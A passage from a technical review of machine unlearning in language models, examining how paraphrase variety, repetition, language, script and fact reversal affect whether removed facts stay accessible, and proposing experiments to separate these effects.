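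Varied phrasing might make removal more selective by reducing the overlap between the gradients of the facts to remove and the facts to keep. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) measured this overlap before and after grokking, a delayed jump in performance on new examples that can come long after a model has fitted its training data. After grokking, the gradients of the forget and retain examples were closer to perpendicular, and unlearning did less collateral damage. Paraphrases might have a similar effect if they lead a model to tie each fact to its own subject instead of to phrases that many facts share. Wu and colleagues did not measure gradients, so this is a guess.

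### Facts that share a passage

Real documents rarely state one fact at a time, so Wu and colleagues fine-tuned another set of models on passages that each summarized everything about one person. One begins "Richard Perry, born in 1956 in Maryland, works as an airline pilot" and goes on to his wife, his four children and his parents. Each person's passage came in three versions that ordered the information differently.

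These models knew the family facts about as well as the models trained on single descriptions, with Llama-2 scoring 0.46 on unseen wordings before removal. Removing 100 random facts from them made the facts to keep fade almost as fast, on average, as the facts to remove. Norm-AUC averaged 0.52 over the three models, two methods and three forget sets. In six of the 18 cases it was below 0.5, meaning the facts to keep faded faster. On TOFU, where every passage was about one author and the request covered whole authors, it was 0.58 to 0.60.

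When the forget set contains the exact training passage, gradient ascent raises the loss on every fact in it, including the ones to keep, which explains part of the problem for that forget set. But the results were no better when the forget set contained only new sentences about the targeted facts.

In the first of two follow-up tests, Wu and colleagues asked the models to forget all 102 facts about 12 people instead of 100 facts scattered across everyone. Norm-AUC rose in all 18 cases, by 0.02 to 0.13. This fits their hypothesis that removal works better when it follows the boundaries of the training passages. However, the models also no longer had to keep some facts about a person while losing others, which might be difficult even if the facts came from separate texts.

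The other test avoids that objection. Wu and colleagues kept the original 100 scattered facts but rewrote each passage as a series of separate sentences, such as "Parker Ross is the wife of Richard Perry." Norm-AUC rose by 0.09 to 0.14 in all 12 cases. The facts still shared a passage and a person, so the way the narrative combined them must have been part of the difficulty. That may not explain the whole increase, because the separate sentences also look more like those in the forget set and the test.

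This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that repeating the full name made a model less dependent on the surrounding text. If training on a narrative passage links Richard Perry's details to one another, an update that targets his job is likely to also disturb what the model has learned about his birthplace.

Suppose someone wants a model to forget Anya's employer but remember her university. A narrow forget set may therefore fail to remove other wordings of the fact about her employer, while also damaging other facts from the same biography.

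Wu and colleagues suggest preparing for this before training by detecting facts that may later need to be removed and rewriting the text so that those facts stand apart. They acknowledge that a developer who can identify such facts could simply leave them out, but reply that people's wishes are hard to predict. For example, some celebrities may want a model to drop the family details on their Wikipedia pages, while others may want it to keep them.

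### Ten times as many biographies

Krishnan and colleagues studied the effect of how often a model sees a fact. They generated biographies for 10,000 invented people as Allen-Zhu and Li did, keeping the sentences in a fixed order. A high-count group and a low-count group each contained about a sixth of the people. The high-count group had ten times as many biographies per person in the training data, with new templates drawn each time. They trained models with GPT-2's design and 20 to 210 million weights from scratch on everyone's biographies, mixed with questions about half of the people.

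At the end of training, the models scored about 99% on completing the biographies, measured by how much their output overlapped with the correct answer. They also answered about 80% of the questions about people whose questions were not in the training data. They learned to answer questions about the high-count group sooner, but the two groups were close by the end.

Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned one attribute at a time, such as the employer. The forget set contained questions and answers, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" with the answer "Meta Platforms". The retain set contained the same question about the people whose questions had been in training. The unlearning used no biographies.

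In the 20-million-weight model, gradient ascent brought the score on employer questions below 20% for both the high-count and low-count groups. The model could still complete many of the biographies, however, and its completion score was about 20 points higher for the high-count group, a difference the question scores did not show. The completion prompts used newly drawn templates, so the model could not simply be reciting a memorized sentence.

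Other results show how much of this depended on the question format:

- When Krishnan and colleagues trained the models to answer "I don't know", the completion score never fell below 98% in either group. They think the models simply memorized the new response, which had not appeared in pretraining.
- Gradient ascent also hurt the models' answers about people outside both the forget set and the retain set. Their question score fell by about 25% and their completion score by about 10%. Some of the apparent forgetting was therefore general damage to question answering.

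Unlike a question, a completion prompt also contains the neighbouring facts that models trained on a fixed sentence order rely on, as Allen-Zhu and Li's probes showed. Gradient ascent on a question that gives only the name might weaken the link from name to employer but leave the link from the other details to employer mostly intact. Repetition would have strengthened that second link more in the high-count biographies. The prompt "Anya Briar Forger worked at", with no biography before it, would test this.

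Larger models lost the answers to the questions but kept more of the completions, so the gap between the two widened with model size. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that complete erasure gets harder as models grow. But they also used a lower learning rate and a higher retain weight for the larger models. The models with 20 and 50 million parameters had a learning rate of 0.0002 and a retain weight of 20, while those with 124 and 210 million had 0.00008 and 25. Smaller steps and more weight on the retained data would also leave more of the biographies intact, so the trend may partly reflect those choices.

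If a model that has unlearned facts through questions can still complete statements of them, one remedy is to add statements to the forget set. *DUET* (2026) tried something close to this with facts from the Harry Potter books. Its method trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that has been told not to reveal the protected content. The usual version unlearns on questions, and a variant unlearns on the same items rewritten as statements. On tests that asked both versions to continue passages, the variant gave the best overall balance between forgetting and retention. The gain came from matching the format of the forget set to that of the test, which helps only if a developer knows which formats people will try.

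### Frequent and rare facts from the web

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the comparison on OLMo, a 7-billion-weight model that had learned from real text and whose pretraining corpus is public. They counted how often the two halves of a fact occurred within 200 tokens of each other, for countries and their capitals, books and their authors, and a mixed set of questions based on Wikipedia. China and Beijing appeared together about 28 million times. Aruba and Oranjestad appeared together 44,341 times, the highest count in the low-count group of capitals. In all three datasets, the median count of the high-count group was more than 100 times that of the low-count group.

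Krishnan and colleagues made the model unlearn either 100 frequent facts or 100 rare ones, then tested it with paraphrased questions. For the same loss of general ability, its answers about frequent facts worsened less than its answers about rare ones. Even when its answers about frequent facts did worsen, the model still recognized the facts. When shown a question with the correct answer and asked whether the answer was true or false, it scored at least 99%.

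That test is lenient because the correct answer was always "True", so a model that tended to say "True" would pass without knowing anything. But that tendency would not explain why rare facts did worse on the same test. The difference between formats also varies across experiments, so no format reliably shows what a model still knows. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, true-or-false questions were among the formats where unlearning caused the most errors, while multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions showed less forgetting.

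The counts also reflect more than repetition. A pair that appears 28 million times does so in a very wide range of wordings, and some passages contain both names without stating the fact. A well-known capital is also connected to much else that a model has learned, about trade, wars, sport and travel, so a method has to disturb more to remove the fact.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Both studies increased exposure and variety together. Krishnan and colleagues gave one group more biographies, each in a new wording. Wu and colleagues tripled the number of wordings while keeping the number of passes fixed, so each fact also appeared three times as often. If variety makes facts easier to remove and repetition makes them harder to remove, the net effect could differ when exposure rises threefold, tenfold or, for facts from the web, several hundredfold. Neither study can show whether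 it does, because neither raised variety or repetition alone.

There is little evidence about the effect of repetition alone. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) removed secrets such as passwords and email addresses from a code-writing model, and used counts of how often each sample was repeated, without rewording, in the training data. The number of duplicates significantly affected how well the model worked after unlearning, and removing samples with few duplicates did less harm. The researchers suggest that such samples may be outliers with a weaker hold on the model. But they did not set the number of copies themselves, and a string that many programmers copy may differ from a rare one in other ways.

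The studies also measured different things. Norm-AUC compares how quickly the unwanted facts fade with how quickly the others do, relative to where each started, but it doesn't measure how much is left. If removal halved Llama-2's score on the family facts, the score would be 0.34 for a model trained on three paraphrases and about 0.24 for one trained on a single description. The model trained on paraphrases would have to lose about 65% of its score to reach 0.24. Removal from this model could be just as selective, or more so, and still leave more of the fact behind at any given stage.

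Krishnan and colleagues looked at what remained of a fact after questions no longer elicited it. This explains much of the apparent contradiction in their small models. It explains less in OLMo, because there they compared frequent and rare facts at the same loss of general ability and relative to their starting scores, which is closer to what Norm-AUC measures. The frequent facts were still harder to remove.

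The studies also used different prompts. Wu and colleagues removed sentences and tested other sentences of the same kind, whereas Krishnan and colleagues removed questions and tested biographies. A removal method may work well across paraphrases but badly across formats, so the same fact in the same model could look easy to remove in one set-up and hard in the other.

The source of the knowledge may matter too. Wu and colleagues unlearned facts that they had just added by fine-tuning, and they leave open whether their results hold for knowledge from pretraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), on models that process both images and text, argues that fine-tuning in reverse may be a fairly direct way to undo fine-tuning, whereas knowledge from pretraining may be deeply entangled with other useful knowledge. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anatomy of Unlearning*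 that earlier work largely ignored where a model had learned the facts to be removed. Their benchmark contains 28,600 Wikidata facts, each labelled with its popularity, which they estimated from Wikipedia link counts and the judgement of language models.

Some facts are harder to remove than others even when they come from the same source and appear equally often in training. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) showed this with TOFU, where every question-answer pair appears in the fine-tuning data equally often. They traced which connections inside the model contributed to each answer and used them to predict which facts would resist removal. Replacing TOFU's usual forget set with facts predicted to be hard to remove lowered an average effectiveness score from 57.8 to 43.7, while using facts predicted to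 be easy raised it to 61.1. The hard cases relied on longer pathways that ended in the model's later layers. Frequency and variety are therefore at most part of the explanation, and experiments on them need many facts per group so that a few unusually hard ones do not determine the result.

### Separating repetition from variety

A cleaner experiment would place three groups of invented people in the same training run.

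| Group | Different biographies per person | Copies of each | Total exposures per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Varied | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Krishnan and colleagues compared the rare group with the varied group. The repeated group differs from the rare group only in repetition and from the varied group only in variety. Adding it would take a small change to their procedure, copying biographies instead of drawing new templates.

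Suppose the experimenters then unlearn the employers with questions, as before. If repetition protects the biographies, the repeated and varied groups should keep much more of their completions than the rare group. If variety protects them, the repeated group should behave like the rare one. Mixed results would also be informative, because repetition may preserve completions of prompts with the old clues while variety preserves answers to unfamiliar prompts.

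The model has to be able to answer questions about all three groups before the removal, or we learn little from comparing them. Mixed training on questions about other people should make this possible, as it did for people with a single biography in Allen-Zhu and Li's models. The experimenters should still score only the prompts that the model could answer beforehand. They should also try separate forget sets of questions, one biography, and ten biographies. This would directly test equal variety, which predicts that only the varied group needs ten biographies.

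For the results to be comparable with both existing studies, the experimenters would have to report the Norm-AUC and how much of each fact is left compared with a retain-only model. They would also need to test some completion prompts that include the whole biography before the employer and others that include only the name.

Researchers have already built most of the tools for testing how varied phrasing and repetition affect later removal. *Facts in Stats* (2025) trains models on synthetic facts, with a setting that controls what share of the available templates each fact appears in. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a resource for later studies, inserts the MUSE news articles during pretraining instead of fine-tuning. It inserts them once, ten times or 100 times, either whole or split into seven paragraphs. The copies are exact, so repetition varies while the wording stays fixed.

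*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares repetition with variety in training Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion weights. One method repeated the same sentence about each fact in two formats, while the other used restatements, question-answer pairs and implications of the fact. The models' accuracy on new questions was 26 to 28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading after repetition, compared with 3 to 4 points higher after varied examples. Nobody has yet made a similar comparison and then tried to remove the facts.

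The three groups should also appear in random order throughout training. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) taught a 3-billion-weight Llama model three responses to unsafe requests, two that complied in different words and one that refused, and varied the order of the training stages. It then used gradient ascent to make one of the compliant responses less likely. The other compliant response also became less likely under some training orders but not others. If an experiment taught the varied biographies last, an effect of recency could therefore look like an effect of variety.

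## Learned access and removed access compared prompt by prompt

A direct test of coverage compares three models on the same prompt forms: the fine-tuned model that learned the facts, the unlearned model made from it, and a retain-only model. On each form, the gap between the fine-tuned and retain-only models measures the access gained in training, and the gap between the fine-tuned and unlearned models measures the access lost in unlearning. If removal mirrors learning, the two gaps are equal on every form.

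### From three probabilities to one number

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, made this comparison on thousands of combinations of model and prompt form. They score a prompt by the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. With $p_{FT}$, $p_O$ and $p_U$ for the scores of the fine-tuned, retain-only and unlearned models, the oracle-normalized residual access is

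$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O} = 1 - \frac{p_{FT} - p_U}{p_{FT} - p_O}.$$

They call the retain-only model the "oracle." R is 0 when the unlearned model matches the retain-only model and 1 when unlearning changed nothing. The table compares three prompt forms using invented numbers.

| Prompt form | Retain-only | Fine-tuned | Unlearned | Gained | Removed | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the forget set | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 4% |
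| Reworded question | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 50% |
| True-or-false question | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 | −20% |

On the reworded question, the unlearned model keeps two thirds of the fine-tuned model's score but only half of what fine-tuning added, because a model that never saw the fact would score 0.20 anyway. The negative value in the last row means the unlearned model gives the right answer less often than a model that never saw the fact, so it is not a better result than 0.

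Subtracting the retain-only score matters a good deal on TOFU. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* found that the retain-only version of Phi-1.5, a small model, had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on answers about the forgotten authors, compared with about 8 on newly written questions and answers. A model evidently learns much of what such answers look like from training on the retained authors.

The retain-only score is uncertain. When the same study retrained its reference model from scratch on invented facts, one fact in ten typically shifted by 0.93 or more in loss, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. This hardly affects R where the gain was large, but it can seriously affect R where the gain was small. For example, if the scores are 0.15 for the fine-tuned model, 0.10 for the retain-only model and 0.12 for the unlearned model, R is 40%, but it would be 57% if the retain-only score were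 0.08.

Skow and colleagues therefore count a form only if the fine-tuned model scores at least 0.10 on it and at least 0.05 above the retain-only model. This fits the definition of coverage, which excludes forms that never gave access. But whether a form gives access can depend on what the model learned about other facts. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models trained on 300 facts written only as statements could never produce them in response to a list-style prompt. When a fifth of the target facts, none of them among the 300, appeared as requests in the same training, accuracy on the 300 rose to 74%. A removal test on a model trained only on statements would leave out list-style prompts, and its result would not carry over to a model also trained on requests.

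### Stopping every method at the same point

A method that lowers scores more on the forget set will usually appear to affect other prompts more broadly. In the toy example, lowering the forget-set prompt's score twice as much also lowers the other prompt's score twice as much, although the overlap between the two prompts is the same. Conversely, a method that has barely started unlearning will appear to have little effect on other prompts.

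Skow and colleagues deal with this by saving the model often during unlearning and keeping the first version that has lost at least 95% of the access gained on the forget set's own questions. They then compare methods on the other forms. The matching is approximate because a method can overshoot 95% between two saved versions. The three methods they tested ended between 97% and 100%.

*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) instead matches methods on how well they preserve performance on other data. It blends the unlearned model's weights with the original ones, using as much of the unlearned model as it can while keeping that performance close to its original level, and then compares how much of the target knowledge is gone. This suits a developer who is choosing a method and won't accept damage beyond a fixed level. For studying how far a removal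 reaches, it is better to compare methods at equal forgetting on the forget set.

### Languages as a large set of prompt forms

Translating a question changes its wording but not the fact it asks for, and Skow and colleagues used 174 combinations of language and script. They translated TOFU by machine and fine-tuned three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 with 4 billion weights and Llama-3.2 with 3 billion) in one language at a time, using 27 languages for each model. They then unlearned 20 of TOFU's 200 authors in the language the model had learned them in, using SimNPO, RMU and GradDiff. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

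| | Question and answer in the trained language | Question in another language, answer in the trained one | Question and answer in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score gained in fine-tuning | +0.82 | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Access removed by SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% |
| Access removed by RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% |
| Access removed by GradDiff | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% |

In the learning experiments, changing only the language of the question reduced the gain by a little over 40%, and changing the language of the answer too reduced it by nearly 90%. Part of the second loss comes from Llama's weakness in some of the languages. On a four-option reading test, it scored about 25% in Somali and Igbo, no better than guessing, so it could hardly have written an author's biography in either.

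If removal mirrored learning exactly, each method would take back an equal share of every gain, so its percentage would be the same in all three columns. SimNPO's percentages fall by 6 points when the question changes and by 15 when both change. RMU's second drop is much larger. GradDiff takes the models below the retain-only level on average when both change.

Skow and colleagues describe the result as an asymmetry between learning and unlearning, and *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* describes unlearning in general as an asymmetric generalization problem. The averages for two of the three methods support a milder conclusion, because unlearning in one language undid most of the gain that learning in that language had produced in the others.

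Individual languages varied far more than the averages. Skow and colleagues write that "less than 20% of alternative access routes" closed as fully as the trained one, but in their table the share of other languages with at least 90% removed was 30.0% for SimNPO, 71.1% for GradDiff and 18.0% for RMU. Only the RMU figure clearly fits the claim, though they may have used a stricter threshold than 90%, since removal in the trained language reached 97% or more.

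The table also gives the access left in the worst language for each model, which averaged 49% for SimNPO, 26% for GradDiff and 75% for RMU. The worst of several dozen noisy ratios will look worse than the rest even if the true values are all alike, so we also checked whether the same languages were repeatedly the worst. For RMU they were, with Russian the worst in 27 of 70 models and English in 10. For SimNPO, no language was the worst in more than 5 of the 70, which could be mostly noise.

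Percentages can also make small remainders look large. When both languages changed, RMU left about 36% of a gain of 0.09, or roughly 0.03. When only the question's language changed, it left 9% of a gain of 0.47, or roughly 0.04. By this estimate, RMU removed a larger share of the gain when only the question's language changed, but left no less of it in absolute terms. The estimate is crude because Skow and colleagues measured the gains in the table from the model before any fine-tuning, not from the retain-only model, and averaged them over languages that the percentages leave out.

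This is one preprint, on models of 3 or 4 billion weights, with invented facts learned in a few passes over the data. It is good evidence that a removal can meet a strict target on the forget set and leave measurable access elsewhere, because that happened with all three model families. It doesn't show whether facts from pretraining, which reached the model in many forms at once, behave the same way. Also, most of its scores are probabilities of a given answer, and a probability of 0.1 doesn't mean that the model would state the fact if asked.

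### Another script, another wording

Differences between languages might reflect a model's poor command of some of them. Skow and colleagues' Hindi experiment mostly avoids this problem by asking the same question in two alphabets. Before unlearning, a model asked which genre the author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in gave the correct answer a score of 0.984 when the question was in Hindi script and 0.538 when it was in Roman letters. Unlearning on Romanized questions lowered the Romanized score to below 0.001 but the Hindi-script score only to 0.955.

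This example has no retain-only score, so R can only be bounded. If the retain-only model would score between 0 and 0.5 on the Hindi-script question, then between 94% and 97% of the access gained there remained.

The example is typical of the 16 runs in the experiment. The loss on the answers rose more when unlearning and testing used the same script than when they used different ones, by 6.05 with SimNPO and 8.26 with RMU. These runs all stopped after 100 updates, not at equal forgetting, so the differences may partly reflect how far the loss in the matched script rose past the retain-only level.

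*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) supports the same conclusion for a fact that a small Llama model already knew. About half of the effect carried over to languages with similar words, such as "ist" and "es" for "is", and much less to Russian and Portuguese. Portuguese uses the same alphabet as English, so the effect seems to depend on the prompts sharing tokens, not just an alphabet.

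To study rewording within English, Skow and colleagues used a linguists' typology of 25 kinds of paraphrase, one of which leaves the question unchanged as a control. A language model wrote 52,916 paraphrases of the 4,000 TOFU questions, skipping kinds that didn't suit a given question. The researchers compared nine kinds in pairs on the same questions and ranked them by how often each gave the correct answer the higher score, counting ties as half.

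| Kind of paraphrase | Wins before unlearning | Wins after SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Different modal verb construction | 77.7% | 67.6% |
| Information moved between main and subordinate clauses | 54.5% | 58.8% |
| Question turned into a command or statement | 53.7% | 58.1% |
| Ordinary synonym | 52.1% | 47.4% |
| Expression equivalent in this context | 53.0% | 45.7% |
| Information reorganized across clauses | 37.3% | 44.2% |
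| One word swapped for a phrase, or the reverse | 45.3% | 43.4% |
| Active turned into passive, or similar | 38.8% | 43.0% |
| Different word order | 37.6% | 41.7% |

The wordings rank in almost the same order before and after removal, with the same top three and a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two columns. So the advantage of the wordings that gave the most access after removal need not come from unlearning. Paraphrases with modal verbs lost some of their lead, but only 28 questions had one.

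A win rate also doesn't show how high the scores are or how far apart they are. A type of paraphrase could win 68% of its comparisons by scoring 0.8 against 0.6, or 0.02 against 0.01. The one pair of scores that Skow and colleagues print suggests that both the scores and the gap can be large. After unlearning, a command to give the full name of an author born in Baku on a certain date still scored 0.827, and a version phrased as a question with the place and date swapped scored 0.621. They don't give the scores from before unlearning, so we can't tell whether the gap is new. They conclude from the Hindi runs that the methods suppress "syntactic routes rather than semantic pathways". The Hindi results do suggest this, and the paraphrase ranking is compatible with it but is weaker evidence.

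*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* provides stronger evidence on wording. It applied several methods to nine models of 360 million to 1.7 billion weights, producing 820 unlearned versions. On held-out paraphrases, it compared each version's loss on the forgotten facts with its loss on invented facts the model had never seen. Between 77% and 87% of the versions made by optimizing a loss on particular texts, as gradient ascent and NPO do, still showed signs of the facts. Methods that edit the weights directly, such as subtracting a task vector, show that removal can extend across wordings, but in these experiments they did more damage to the facts they should have kept.

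Varying the syntax of the forget set is another way to widen a removal. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), standard unlearning mostly suppresses the template of the answer and leaves the keywords that carry the fact. Unlearning on the varied set suppressed both. In a test that supplied the template, the attack success rate was 0.3 after 25 steps and zero after that.

Averaging results across prompt types can also hide a gap. *Cascade* (2026) tests removal on TOFU with 4,400 prompts of five types (the original question, a paraphrase, an indirect question, a partial clue and an explicit request to reconstruct the answer) and reports the plain average over the types. A model that leaks fully on one type and not at all on the other four would get an average leak of 20%. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) also reports the worst case over its variants, which include paraphrases, and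 found that an earlier evaluation had considerably overestimated how well unlearning worked.

### Whether the forms that gain most also lose most

Skow and colleagues checked whether the languages that gained most in fine-tuning also lost most in unlearning. For each model, they ranked the other languages by gain and by loss and correlated the two rankings. When only the question changed language, the median correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99 for every model and method. When the answer changed language too, it was between 0.60 and 0.90 for SimNPO and GradDiff, and for RMU it was 0.74 in Aya, 0.45 in Qwen and 0.35 in Llama.

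The correlation between gain and loss can make learning and unlearning look more symmetric than they are. The gain is the fine-tuned score minus the score before fine-tuning, and the loss is the fine-tuned score minus the unlearned one. The fine-tuned score appears in both, so any error in it pushes gain and loss in the same direction. The correlation also doesn't measure how complete the forgetting is. A method that removed a tenth of the gain in every language would produce a perfect correlation while leaving nearly everything accessible, and Skow and colleagues caution that agreement doesn't mean more complete forgetting. Measuring the gain on half of the facts and the loss on the other half would at least remove the shared error.

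Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, found a case in which learning and unlearning carried over differently between languages. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on TOFU in one of five languages and scored answers by whether they meant the same as the correct one. A model trained in Turkish scored 99 on Turkish questions and 11 on English ones. Although the model could barely answer in English, unlearning through English cut its Turkish score by 55 points, while unlearning through Turkish cut its English score by only 4.

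This is partly because the English score missed many facts that the model could retrieve from an English question but could not express in English. When Xiang and colleagues told the same model to reply in Turkish, its score on English questions rose by 33 points. Language pairs with larger gains from this instruction also tended to show more transfer of unlearning, with a rank correlation of 0.60. An English question answered in English and the same question answered in Turkish are therefore different prompt forms, and a test that scores only the first can badly misjudge access.

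The unlearning method may have contributed too. In their main experiments, Xiang and colleagues trained the model to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer, and a habit of refusing questions about an author might spread between languages more easily than a fact does. That can't be the whole explanation, since they saw similar patterns with gradient ascent and NPO. Surface similarity between languages also seems to matter. Unlearning in German lowered the Turkish-trained model's Turkish score by 29 points, compared with 17 for Chinese and 16 for Russian, which don't share the Latin alphabet with Turkish and German.

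These scores have no retain-only baseline, so some of the 11 points in English may come from guessing. Each forget set covered only two authors, although Xiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with five different pairs.

### Facts learned in several forms

In most of these experiments the model learned the facts in a single language, which is the case most favourable to symmetry. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Aya model on TOFU in ten languages and then unlearned two authors in one of them. The effect stayed mostly in that language, with some spread between close or widely used pairs such as English and French. Three methods gave similar patterns, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.92. The paper reports the unlearned score as a fraction of the fine-tuned score without subtracting the retain-only score, so its figures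 may overstate how much of the learning remains.

Skow and colleagues do subtract it in their experiments with six languages. They fine-tuned each model on three sets of six languages, then used SimNPO to unlearn in every possible combination of one, two or three of the six. The figures here are averages over the nine pairings of model and language set, in one training order.

| Languages in the forget set, out of six learned | Access left in the other languages |
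|---|---|
| One | 82% |
| Two | 59% |
| Three | 36% |

When the model had learned the facts in only one language, unlearning them in that language with SimNPO left about 18% of the access it had gained in the other languages. When it had learned them in six languages, unlearning them in one left 82%. This matches the toy example, where a prompt kept more of its access if the model had also trained on it directly.

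The choice of forms mattered as well as their number. In the set with several less widely used languages, the worst three languages to unlearn in left about twice as much access as the best three. After unlearning in all six, 14% of generated answers fully disclosed the fact, compared with 55% after unlearning in English alone, but the share of gibberish rose from 3% to 17%. Skow and colleagues measured almost the same damage to retained facts for all six languages (0.130) as for English alone (0.129), although they say that unlearning in all six does more. Only the best set of three did less damage, at 0.105, and they picked that set after seeing the results.

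These results support the equal-variety claim much more strongly than the earlier comparison of one description with three paraphrases, where a varied forget set helped about equally whichever way the model had learned the fact. Three English paraphrases share most of their words, so unlearning one probably affects the others, while a Hindi question and its English translation share almost no words. A forget set may therefore need to match the number of forms that overlap little with one another, which can be much smaller than the number of wordings in the training data.

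## Whether removal reaches the reverse direction and implied facts

Ordinary training on a fact in one order does almost nothing to teach a model the reverse, even though the two versions use nearly the same words. A fact that a model learned in both orders may therefore need to be removed in both, but that depends on how the model stores the two versions.

### What each theory predicts

A model that can answer in both directions may store the fact separately for each order, as Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded, or store it once and look it up from either end. For an invented fact, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", the two theories make these predictions.

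| How the model learned the fact | Order used in the forget set | Prediction if each order has its own entry | Prediction if one entry serves both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first only | Name first | Access from the name closes; the reverse never worked | The same |
| Both orders | Name first | Access from the name closes; access from the description remains | Both close |
| Both orders | Description first | Access from the description closes; access from the name remains | Both close |
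| Both orders | Both orders | Both close | Both close |
| Name first only, but with blank-filling that made the reverse work | Name first, with ordinary next-token ascent | Access from the name closes; access from the description remains | Both close |

The two theories differ only on facts the model can produce in both directions. Real networks may fall between them, storing the two directions as separate entries that share some weights. Removing a fact in one direction would then weaken it in the other by an amount that depends on how much the entries overlap, as with the two prompts in the toy example.

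Which words the forget loss is applied to may matter as much as their order. In Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments, reverse accuracy fell to zero when the model was never trained to predict the name. If unlearning mirrors this, gradient ascent can affect the reverse question only if it lowers the probability of the name given the description. Ascent on the answer to "Who is Daphne Barrington?" would not lower that probability.

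Unlearning may not mirror learning exactly, because even in learning, the training needed to reverse a fact differed between models. When Coda-Forno and colleagues changed which parts of the abstract-symbol facts they blanked out, the left-to-right models managed some reversal whenever those parts included the name. The BERT-style models succeeded reliably only if training blanked out both the name and the description.

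Masked diffusion models may need less text to forget a fact in both directions. In Jeon and colleagues' account, training on one sentence teaches both associations. If so, gradient ascent on that sentence with the same random masking should weaken both, without a reversed version in the forget set, though this is only a prediction.

### Reversed questions in existing tests

A reversed question is a fair test only if its answer follows from the original fact. Jeon and colleagues point out that "A is B" and "B is A" are shorthand, and that swapping the two names may not give a valid reversal. The reverse of "Alice's husband is Bob" is "Bob's wife is Alice". A model that fails an invalid reversal after unlearning would probably have failed it before.

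*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models on reversed questions after changing what they know. The four-option questions came from knowledge graphs built with GPT-4o in biology, economics, history and physics. The study changed facts in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights, using either the editing method AlphaEdit or the unlearning method ReLearn. As the training data grew from one example to 10,000, scores on direct questions changed at first and then levelled off or fell, while scores on reversed questions stayed high.

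ReLearn seems to have changed one direction and left the other intact, but the experiment has problems as a test of removal. ReLearn was used here to train the models on a replacement answer, so the result is more about overwriting a fact than deleting it. The facts are also famous, and the pretraining data probably contained them in both orders, in unknown proportions.

Some of the reversed questions don't depend on the changed fact either. One direct question is what year Einstein published general relativity, and the reversed one is which scientist published it in 1915. A model trained to give 1920 as the year could still answer "Einstein". In biology, the reversed question is which molecule's structure scientists determined in 1953 "as a double helix", and the quoted words are enough to answer it.

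RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge about famous people, also has reversed questions among its probes. It has the same difficulty with pretraining.

No experiment yet seems to control the order of name and description in both training and removal. One could fine-tune a model on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, stating a third of the facts name first, a third description first and a third in both orders. Separate copies of the model would then unlearn some facts from each group, using name-first texts, description-first texts or both. Each run would stop after the same loss of access on its own forget set. The experimenters would then test each fact in both directions and subtract the score of a retain-only model. If the model stores the two orders separately, facts learned in both should remain mostly accessible in whichever direction the forget set omits.

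In such an experiment, gradient ascent on a complete sentence also lowers the probability of the name at its start, making "Barrington" less likely after "Daphne". The model might then fail the reversed question because it can't finish the name, even though it still associates the description with the right person. Computing the loss only on the words after the name would avoid this. The test also needs reversed questions about people outside the forget set, to detect whether the model has become worse at producing names in general.

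### Facts that follow from other facts

A reversed fact is the simplest case of a fact that follows from another. If Wyatt Ross's mother is Camila Flores, then Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. Ignoring stepchildren, the same conclusion follows from two other facts, that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule, among others, to study such cases.

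They call an unlearning method deep if the target fact no longer follows from what the model still knows. Let K be the facts the model knew beforehand, U the facts it has lost and $\mathcal{R}$ a set of rules. Let $\Omega(K, \mathcal{R})$ stand for K together with everything the rules allow one to deduce from it. Removal of a fact k is deep if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, \mathcal{R}).$$

Wu and colleagues' dataset, now called Eval-DU, has 400 family relations and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, with 48 rules that connect the relations. They fine-tuned four models on it and chose 55 family facts as targets. They removed one target at a time, with only that target in the forget set. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* based its paraphrased family facts on the same dataset.

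To score the result, they look for minimal sets of facts. Removing a minimal set blocks every deduction of the target, and every fact in the set is needed to do so. Suppose a model knows only the four facts above and only the two rules apply. A method must then remove the target, the fact about Wyatt's mother, and either the fact about his father or the one about Camila's husband. This gives two minimal sets of three facts each.

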